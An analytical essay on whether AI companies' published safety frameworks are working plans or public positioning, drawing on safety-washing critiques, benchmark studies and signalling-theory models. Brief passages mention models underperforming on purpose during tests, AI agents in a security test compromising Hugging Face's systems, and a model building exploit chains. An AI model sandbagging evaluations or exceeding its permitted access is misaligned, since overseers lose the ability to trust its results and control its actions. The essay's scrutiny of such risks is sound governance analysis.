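# Whether AI company safety documents function as plans or as positioning

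## The documents and the ways they are read

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about how they intend to keep those systems from doing extreme harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks on their own. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the promises in the documents are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

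People who know the documents well disagree about their purpose. Some read them as plans that the companies act on. Others read them as positioning, published mainly to influence regulators, investors, customers or recruits rather than to direct the company's own conduct. The dispute is about whether companies mean what they publish, which is separate from whether the plans would work, since a company can sincerely follow a bad plan.

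### What the companies publish

People arguing about "AI safety plans" can misunderstand each other from the start because one is thinking of a chief executive's essay and another of a table of test thresholds.

Strategy statements explain how a company or its safety team expects to make advanced AI safe, usually without setting operating rules. One example is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Amodei argues that a company that builds AI carefully can pull the rest of the industry toward safer practice, and he proposes five principles for legislation. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. This is a serious statement, but he attaches no test to it, so nobody inside or outside the company could tell when the condition had been met.

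OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is closer to a rulebook. It contains early guidelines on what the company should document before it continues a large training run. The guidelines are modeled on the safety case, a structured argument about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

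A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. The three oldest are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They are built from if-then commitments, in which the company promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, it will have specified safeguards in place or pause work until they are.

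Other documents report on particular models. A system card accompanies a new model and gives the results of its safety tests. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter companion of the same sort, on the day it released the model GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these come out every three to six months, cover all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

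Outsiders can dispute claims like these in a way they cannot dispute an aspiration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did so with access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

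Companies write the last group of documents because the law requires them to. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for such laws and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy, so a promise in the RSP may not appear in the document with legal force. Securities law also requires filings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's share prospectus contains statements about where the company stands relative to its own safety thresholds.

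### Inside an if-then commitment

OpenAI's commitment on cyberattacks is worth examining because the company has had to use it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of danger the company tracks. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model needs those safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical.

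In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical threshold in either of two ways:

- With the help of tools but without human intervention, it finds "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develops working exploits for them.
- It devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, with only a high-level goal to go on.

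Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, so the decision about whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on the tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests the company ran on Astra before release. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that were not among them. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI weighed the results together and concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

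The safeguard half of the commitment was much less detailed. OpenAI had listed illustrative safeguards for the High level in an appendix, but its only instruction for the Critical level was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. By September 2026 it had decided that these should keep malicious users from extracting attacks from the model, and should detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI reported that, in its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

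OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result.

A commitment differs from a description of good practice because it sets a consequence for not meeting it. OpenAI is supposed to halt if the safeguard is missing, but it reported a delay of several weeks to parts of Astra's development and release. It also paused certain training runs for two weeks, but linked that pause to an incident in which AI agents running a security test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and,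 in the same post, that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework itself.

A sympathetic reader will see a commitment that held back a valuable product, while a suspicious one will notice that the public learned of the crossing and the all-clear at the same time, and that "delayed parts of" is weaker than "halt".

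### How the frameworks spread, and to whom

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve policies cover safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, but METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's policy deals with malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs more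 than with catastrophe.

Lawmakers were among the frameworks' readers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic had hoped for this, and it has also kept rewriting its own policy. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current in December 2026, dates from July.

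Recruits also read safety documents, or at least hear about them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many people joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for, and reports asking new hires to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, Amodei says, almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei presents this as how one firm's good conduct spreads to others. Amodei is also saying that a reputation for safety wins recruits from competitors, which gives a company a reason to publish safety documents whether or not it means them.

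### Four readings and what each predicts

Suppose a new model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. The safeguard the framework requires is two months late, and a rival is about to release a comparable model with weaker protections. What the company does next depends on what kind of document the framework is.

If a safety document is a sincere operating plan, the company waits when the document requires it and bears the loss. Companies have described their own frameworks this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Writing about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI said its framework had already guided it through earlier transitions. It cited June 2025, when its models neared the High threshold for biology and it set out steps to strengthen safeguards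 and expand testing.

But what a sincere company does depends on what it promised, and promises differ. Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under its 2026 policy, whether it must delay depends on its competitors. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models while it has a significant lead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. If a close rival has weak measures, neither promise applies. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the commitments do not cover. If it goes ahead largely because others are imposing similar risks anyway, it must publish its analysis of the competition, and the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with power over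 board seats. So in the imagined case, releasing the model would have broken the early policy but would not break the present one, provided Anthropic met those publication and approval requirements.

Such latitude leads other readers to see a hedged statement for outside audiences. On this view, the company believes roughly what it writes but words it to avoid binding itself. When a safeguard is late, the company uses an exception, limits the release, or amends the text beforehand, and nobody can point to a sentence it violated. Some critics in the AI safety community read Anthropic's first policy this way, complaining that it left unclear when the company would pause, for how long, and what would let it resume. Defenders replied that the policy contained a pause commitment in bold type, with a list of the safeguards that had to come first.

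Some critics were harsher, arguing that the policy served largely to advertise Anthropic as safe and trustworthy, and that the phrase "responsible scaling" itself sounded like propaganda. This is the charge of safety-washing, that a company presents itself as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. Anyone who believes the charge would expect the company to release the model on schedule, after finding that the tests were inconclusive or that its existing safeguards were sufficient, and to hold back only where outsiders could see.

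The last reading, which comes from Anthropic itself, is that a published target can be a forcing function. The target isn't binding, but people work harder to meet it because missing it would be embarrassing. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, described the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its progress publicly. In February 2026 it set one goal, with "moderate confidence", of having an internal method by 1 January 2027 for finding ways around its safeguards that would match everything the outside participants in its bug bounty had found. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. That fits the reading, though a company that sets its own targets can also choose ones it expects to reach.

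If a forcing function works, the safeguard in the imagined case is two months late instead of six. The company still admits the miss and may well release anyway. On the day of the decision, it could look just like a company with a hedged statement. The two would differ in how many people they had moved onto the work in the months before and what else they had put off.

A document can also serve more than one purpose. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had wanted the original RSP to make its own staff treat safeguards as launch requirements, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, build agreement about the risks, and lay the groundwork for governments to act on dangers that no company could handle alone. Only the first of these aims concerns Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic says that part worked, because having to comply led it to build better filters against requests about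 chemical and biological weapons, but that agreement about the risks mostly did not emerge. A policy can therefore be a working plan for the safeguards a company can manage alone and closer to advocacy for the rest.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is similarly divided about the company as a whole, crediting it with good acts that required substantial sacrifice but finding others deeply disappointing. A month after that post, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the sincere reading, we would expect Anthropic to wait when a safeguard is late. A sceptic would want to know how long the pause lasts once a rival releases a model, and whether Anthropic keeps working on its next model during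 the pause.

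## The charge of safety-washing and the charge of inadequacy

A critic who calls a safety framework "safety-washing" may mean that the company is insincere, that it will give way under pressure, or just that its plan is bad. Some of these criticisms don't involve deceit, even though the word sounds like an accusation of lying.

### Where the word comes from

The term "safety-washing" is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product seem kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post opens with a small butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. Scholl cautioned that these figures seem to come from a book hostile to Chevron. The AI example was a start-up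 that planned to teach models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected more safety-washing as AI safety attracted money and talent.

One commenter on the post recalled hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Academics there also had an older term, "ethics-washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) applies that term to cases where ethics helps a company's reputation but does not bind the company. The paper examines 454 documents that OpenAI published between 2015 and mid-2025. Only 16 of the 424 web articles among them contained any form of the word "ethics". In 2024 the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. These counts show which problems OpenAI prefers to talk about, but not whether it keeps its promises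 about them.

The fullest early account is by Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, who listed ways of doing it:

- choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient
- saying "safety" when the work is really about other things the public wants, such as unbiased or inoffensive models
- setting up a safety team and showing it off to the media without giving it much power
- promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy

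The harms on Vaintrob's list fall mostly on people outside the company. They lose track of what matters, work for or give money to companies they would otherwise avoid, and relax when they shouldn't. The company loses its reason to improve, since it already has the approval that real safety work would have earned. Vaintrob wrote before any company had a safety framework, so the list does not include publishing a detailed policy and then ignoring it. The closest example is the powerless safety team, because the company can point to a real team just as it can point to a real policy.

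### When a safety score measures capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave the term "safety-washing" a narrower, technical meaning. They asked whether benchmarks that researchers present as tests of safety measure anything beyond a model's general capability. If the benchmarks don't, a company can train a bigger model and report its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

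The method has three steps. First, they collected the scores of a set of models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering such things as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Next, they used principal component analysis to find the single direction, PC₁, along which the models differed most, and gave each model i a capabilities score:

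capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched (the Spearman correlation). A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

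| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
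| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that unlock forbidden help | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first four rows are effectively capability tests, and Ren and colleagues found the same of around half the safety benchmarks they examined. In the bottom two rows the correlation is negative, because the more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

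Ren and colleagues' clearest example of misuse involves one version of a bias test called BBQ, whose scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's makers had included that version as a comparison for the real test, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result, which Ren and colleagues call a mistake. They attribute safety-washing partly to public relations, and also to researchers courting grantmakers and a habit of treating whatever a safety team releases as safety research. They write that companies can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not".

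The models in the study are now old, and a score that rises with capability can still describe something worth having, such as fewer false answers. But the score can't show that the company did anything for safety beyond making the model stronger. That is a good reason to read system card results warily, but it has little bearing on whether a company will honour an if-then commitment. The term "safety-washing" has since come to have even less to do with motive. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper on language models, uses it to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate how safe models are.

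### Three accusations

All three accusations that critics conflate came up in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

Some critics said the companies were insincere about safety. One was Uljan Sharka, who runs a competitor, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety to get the government to ban cheaper rivals. McNamee was guessing at a motive, and Sharka stands to gain if people believe him. Proving the charge would require evidence of what the companies' leaders privately believed or intended.

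Coxon's own complaint was different. In a post that Legum quotes, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade, which credits them with sincerity about the danger. But he also told Axios, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He is charging companies with weak commitment, meaning that they believe what they publish but will not hold to it under enough pressure. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes a similar charge from a watchdog's records, finding that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. This charge depends much more on a company's record under pressure than on its leaders' private beliefs.

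The third accusation came from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science work, the research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Saying so in public makes it hard to accuse him of making the company's safety work look better than it is. His point was that the plan is inadequate, or missing, however much the people involved care.

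The two charges have different remedies, so it matters which is right. Legal penalties for breaking published commitments would do a lot to keep a company from abandoning its commitments under pressure, but they would do very little if the company is faithfully following a plan that cannot work, and might even make that plan harder to change.

### An inadequacy argument that needs no bad faith

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make the case for inadequacy in detail. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

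1. Engineers building a bridge can estimate how bad a collapse would be. Nobody can set such a limit for frontier AI, and leading developers themselves talk of human extinction.
2. A company doing work like this should therefore estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers it has not thought of, and stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits.
3. The companies instead list the dangers they can foresee and test for those. Nobody can know that such a list is complete.
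4. The tests can miss dangers that are on the list. A test shows the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it and a capable model may underperform on purpose.
5. No company describes a process for estimating how likely it is to have overlooked a danger, missed one in testing, or relied on a safeguard that fails.
6. The companies therefore have no published basis for treating the remaining risk as acceptable, and their frameworks imply a confidence they have not justified.

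Anthropic's treatment of persuasion illustrates the third step. The company wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same policy, it also promised to make a compelling case that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Anthropic may have meant both statements, but they conflict, because its limited understanding of persuasive models is not evidence that they pose little risk.

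For the fourth step, Collman and colleagues insert the words they think the companies left out. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse". The corrected version covers models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks, so a dangerous model that passes the tests gets no extra protection.

The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. Any probability a company assigned to unforeseen dangers would be a guess, and printing it in an official document might make it look like a measurement. Collman and colleagues reply that even a rough guess is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance, and that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. A defender could answer that NASA knows far more about how rockets fail than anyone knows about how a new model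 might fail. Honest people could still disagree about which approach is good risk management.

Collman and colleagues complained that Anthropic had never published an analysis weighing the risk it creates against the risk it reduces. Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint. Its risk reports must now cover that comparison, though they don't have to quantify it.

The three think an honest estimate would frighten investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist, and they say it is no coincidence that the estimates are missing. But they admit that they "can only guess" how much to blame on honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning or "cynical craft". None of the six steps depends on these suspicions about motive.

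### Telling the combinations apart

If sincerity and adequacy are separate questions, a safety document can be sincere and adequate, sincere but inadequate, insincere but adequate, or neither. For each combination, the table gives a hypothetical observation that would fit only that one.

| | The plan would work | The plan would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company means it | The company holds back a finished model over a missing safeguard that no outsider knew about. Once installed, the safeguard withstands a year of determined attacks. | The company holds back the model in the same way. It installs the safeguard exactly as written, and outsiders defeat it within days. |
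| The company does not mean it | Independent engineers build the safeguard from the published description and it works. The company's own logs show that staff switched it off wherever outsiders could not look. | Internal messages show that leaders knew the safeguard would not work and never installed it. They published the description because it would reassure regulators. |

Each cell requires two facts, one about how the company behaved and one about how the safeguard performed, but public evidence usually supplies only one. OpenAI's delay of parts of Astra's release is some evidence about whether the company is sincere about its framework. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's tests is evidence about whether the safeguards work, but neither fact answers both questions.

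Weak commitment has no cell of its own because it unfolds over time. A company can belong in the top row on the day it publishes and in the bottom row a year later, after a rival has pulled ahead. The evidence would be a rule that the company kept while it was easy to keep and dropped when a competitor released a product.

### From a weak plan to bad faith

A weak safety plan is evidence that a company isn't serious only to the extent that a serious company would be less likely than an unserious one to produce the same plan.

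To argue that a weak plan is a sign of bad faith, a critic has to show that a better option was known and feasible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of insincere companies would publish a weak plan, and so would 80% of sincere ones, because nobody knows how to write a strong one. An observer who sees a weak plan should then raise the probability of insincerity from 50% to only about 53%. If the weakness was easy to fix, so that only 30% of sincere companies but still 90% of insincere ones would have left it in, the observer should raise it from 50% to 75%.

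Safety-washing is often hard to prove. A commenter on Vaintrob's post pointed out that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, while experts still disagree about the right approach to AI safety. The commenter described a researcher who takes the near-term dangers of AI seriously, finds the arguments about extinction flimsy, and so works on the harms of existing systems. A loose definition would count this as safety-washing, even though the researcher honestly holds a minority (or perhaps majority) opinion. The commenter feared that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety, and Vaintrob agreed this was a good point. Vaintrob still wanted to distinguish that researcher from one who finds the hardest safety problems daunting, picks an easier problem and calls the result "safety", though the two might publish identical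 papers.

### From sincere authors to a plan

Defenders of the companies tend to make the opposite mistake. They know people who work there, find them thoughtful and worried, and conclude that the documents must be plans. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, blames this partly on social overlap between the companies and the people who study AI safety. It grants that most employees are known to be "well-meaning, competent people", but argues that they work under so much pressure that outsiders should stop presuming good faith when a company's reports give reason for doubt.

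Another, simpler objection is that someone can be sincere about the danger without having decided what to do about it. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and observes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei may well be sincere, but neither his belief in the danger nor Hubinger's candour amounts to a rule about when to stop.

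Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI offered a more useful standard in *A challenge for AGI organizations*, a 2022 post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up. In their view, an organisation with a plan states its crucial assumptions in one place, so that people can spot contradictions and notice when the plan changes. They wanted something much more concrete than a promise to be especially conscientious once the powerful system exists, so even a sincere document can fail their standard.

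Charitable readers can also find commitments that nobody made. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* was written when Google DeepMind's framework did not yet commit the company to any safeguards. It describes a "vague sense" in several groups that companies would probably commit to policies requiring rigorous safety cases before they went ahead with dangerous models. No framework clearly contained that commitment or explained how anyone would enforce it.

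### What loose accusations cost

The companies' defenders make a good point that careless use of the word "safety-washing" punishes disclosure, because critics can quote only the companies that publish. When Anthropic admitted that it had left persuasion out of its commitments, Collman and colleagues thanked it for being explicit and then used the admission as an example of a gap. A company that had never mentioned persuasion would have given them nothing to quote. They also spent most of their review on Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought those frameworks were the stronger ones. That is a sensible way to test an industry's best efforts, but a hurried reader could conclude that these two companies were the worst.

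Yudkowsky and Soares handled this better. They disagreed with OpenAI's plan, published in 2022, to use AI to help align AI, but they strongly and publicly supported the company for having a plan and stating it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind, which had not published one.

Companies also do harm when they publish safety documents late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from 2025, recounts how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results, while OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Until Google published its results, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. They were worse off than if Google had published a weak safety case, which they could at least have criticised.

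*Fighting scope and frame control* accepts that pressure on the more open companies may make them less open, but still argues for much more pressure on every company, in proportion to its failings. It proposes that rating schemes mark companies down for not publishing a framework and for not disclosing incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows how comparative grading can also penalize companies that disclose little. Anthropic came first overall, partly for its relatively strong transparency, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. However, under such a scheme a company can also gain marks for transparency by publishing documents that it does not follow.

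The reply about disclosure is also weaker than it was. Companies gain recruits and customers from a reputation for safety, so it is fair to question them about the documents that help create it. Under California's law, large developers can no longer avoid criticism by publishing nothing, though they can still write more vaguely.

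## What signalling theory says would separate a plan from positioning

A company can publish a promise to pause work on a dangerous model whether or not it intends to do so. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, studies what an observer can learn in cases like this. Economists developed it with job applicants and sellers in mind, but it also applies to if-then commitments such as Anthropic's early promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

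### Promises that cost nothing

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender who knows the truth sends a message, and a receiver who cannot check it chooses an action that affects them both. With a safety document, the sender is a company that knows how willing it is to pause, and the receiver is a regulator that decides how closely to supervise it.

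Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course that a sender's messages carry no information if it wants the same response whatever the truth is. Every AI company would like the regulator's trust, whether or not it would ever pause. If a particular wording reliably won that trust, companies that would never pause would copy it, and the regulator would learn to ignore it.

Pledges can still convey some information, because companies and regulators want some of the same things. Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose a company's willingness to pause lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each company would like the regulator to place it 0.1 too high. Under the formula in Wolitzky's notes, a company can then credibly convey only whether it is above or below 0.3. The regulator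 will guess 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the higher one. A company at exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If companies wanted to look 0.25 more willing than they were, they could not credibly convey even this much.

So an ordinary wish to look good is enough to make communication vague. That is a reason not to treat vague wording as proof of bad faith, and also to place little extra trust in precise wording that nothing enforces.

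Comparisons can be more believable than boasts. Wolitzky describes a seller who earns the same profit on either of two goods and knows which one the buyer would value more. The seller has no reason to lie about that, and in the example, revealing it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a company might credibly report that its safeguards against biological weapons are further along than its safeguards against cyberattacks, though this would not show that either set was any good.

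*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end. At the other end, speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever they disclose. A test result that an outside evaluator can reproduce is close to that end. A promise about a decision several years away is close to cheap talk, at least until someone attaches a penalty to breaking it.

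### When a cost makes a signal believable

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn about applicants whose ability it cannot see. In the paper's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

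Reaching y* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. Getting that much education costs the less productive workers y*, so they won't do it if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive workers y*/2, so they will do it as long as y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education adds nothing to productivity in the example.

If education were equally hard for all workers, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Likewise, a pause, however expensive, separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if it is harder on the insincere ones. Both may lose the same sales by pausing, but a company that fears its own model also avoids a release it believes is dangerous.

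Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs any company $100 million a month and that a reputation for caution is worth $120 million in total. An insincere company would pause for one month to gain the reputation, but not for two. A sincere company that values the avoided danger at $60 million a month has a net cost of $40 million a month, so it would pause for up to three months. Since both companies would pause for one month, a pause is good evidence of sincerity only if it lasts at least two.

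Spence adds that people getting an education don't have to think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, a company that pauses only to finish a safeguard still gives outsiders evidence of its sincerity. But a delay is weak evidence if the product wasn't ready or the company was short of chips, because then an insincere company would have waited too.

Some costly signals are better evidence of a plan than others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes public commitments to test AI models as "tying hands", because the speaker faces consequences for backing down. It classes large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, because the investor has to spend the money at the start.

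Patell and Guest (2026) show in *Demonstrating Restraint* why sunk costs can be misleading signals. They examine how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains even more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one does, so it would be willing to spend at least as much to look restrained. Money already spent also doesn't change what the state will want to do later. The argument doesn't transfer exactly to companies, but it does apply to a large safety budget. A company that plans to release its model regardless may fund a safety team well because the team makes it look careful, and when the time comes to decide, the money is already spent whether or not the company releases the model.

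### When the promise falls due

A promise can also fail even if nobody lied. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem, now called time inconsistency, in a 1977 paper on economic policy. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. Once the houses exist, its best choice is to protect them, so people who foresee this will build anyway.

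A company that promises to pause if its model crosses a threshold has a similar problem. By the time that happens, recruits have joined and legislators have held off, so the company already has most of the benefit of promising, and pausing would mostly bring losses. Breaking the promise can then be its best choice, even if nothing unexpected has happened since it made the promise.

Usually, unexpected things have also happened. Patell and Guest identify two changes that weaken a state's promises, and both can also happen in a company. In a power shift, the gain from breaking the promise becomes much larger than the penalty that seemed adequate when the state made it. For a company, this might happen when a model earns ten times what anyone forecast. In a type shift, the decision-makers' goals change, either because new people have taken over or because the same people have changed their minds.

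A broken pledge is therefore poor evidence that the people who wrote it were insincere at the time, but much better evidence about how far to trust the company's next pledge.

### A pledge to pause, in numbers

A small model shows when a company that does not want to pause would still publish the pledge. The figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

- b = 50 is what the company gains by publishing, from recruits, customers and friendlier regulators.
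- q = 0.2 is the chance that a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.
- c = 400 is the cost of honouring the pledge if that happens.
- p = 0.5 is the chance that outsiders catch the company if it breaks the pledge.
- L = 300 is what it loses if they do.

It is easiest to start from the end. At the threshold, the company can pay c = 400 to pause or face an expected loss of pL = 150 for breaking its word, so it breaks its word. Looking ahead to this, it publishes if

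b > q × min(c, pL)

Here 50 is greater than 0.2 × 150 = 30, so the company publishes a pledge it does not intend to keep and expects a net gain of 20.

A sincere company, which would pause anyway, also publishes, because the pledge adds nothing to its costs. Rearranging the condition shows that an insincere company publishes only if q is below b/pL, which is one third. Readers can therefore infer sincerity from publication only when q is above one third, because below that level both kinds of company publish.

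This is why a pledge made years before the threshold is such weak evidence. The company is unlikely to have to act within the period it is considering, and any penalty is far off. If the loss would come in five years and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, the expected loss of 150 is equivalent to only about 93 today, and the expected gain from publishing rises from 20 to 31. The same pledge made when q is 0.9 would be much stronger evidence.

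The table changes one or two figures at a time and leaves out discounting.

| Change to the example | What the insincere company does at the threshold | Expected gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Breaks the pledge | 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 20 |
| The threshold is close (q = 0.9) | Breaks the pledge | 50 − 0.9 × 150 = −85 |
| Hedged wording makes a breach hard to prove (p = 0.1) | Breaks the pledge | 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 44 |
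| The company can rewrite the pledge first, at a cost of 60 in embarrassment | Rewrites it | 50 − 0.2 × 60 = 38 |
| Being caught is ruinous (L = 1,000) | Honours the pledge | 50 − 0.2 × 400 = −30 |
| Being caught is ruinous and the threshold is unlikely (L = 1,000, q = 0.1) | Honours the pledge | 50 − 0.1 × 400 = 10 |

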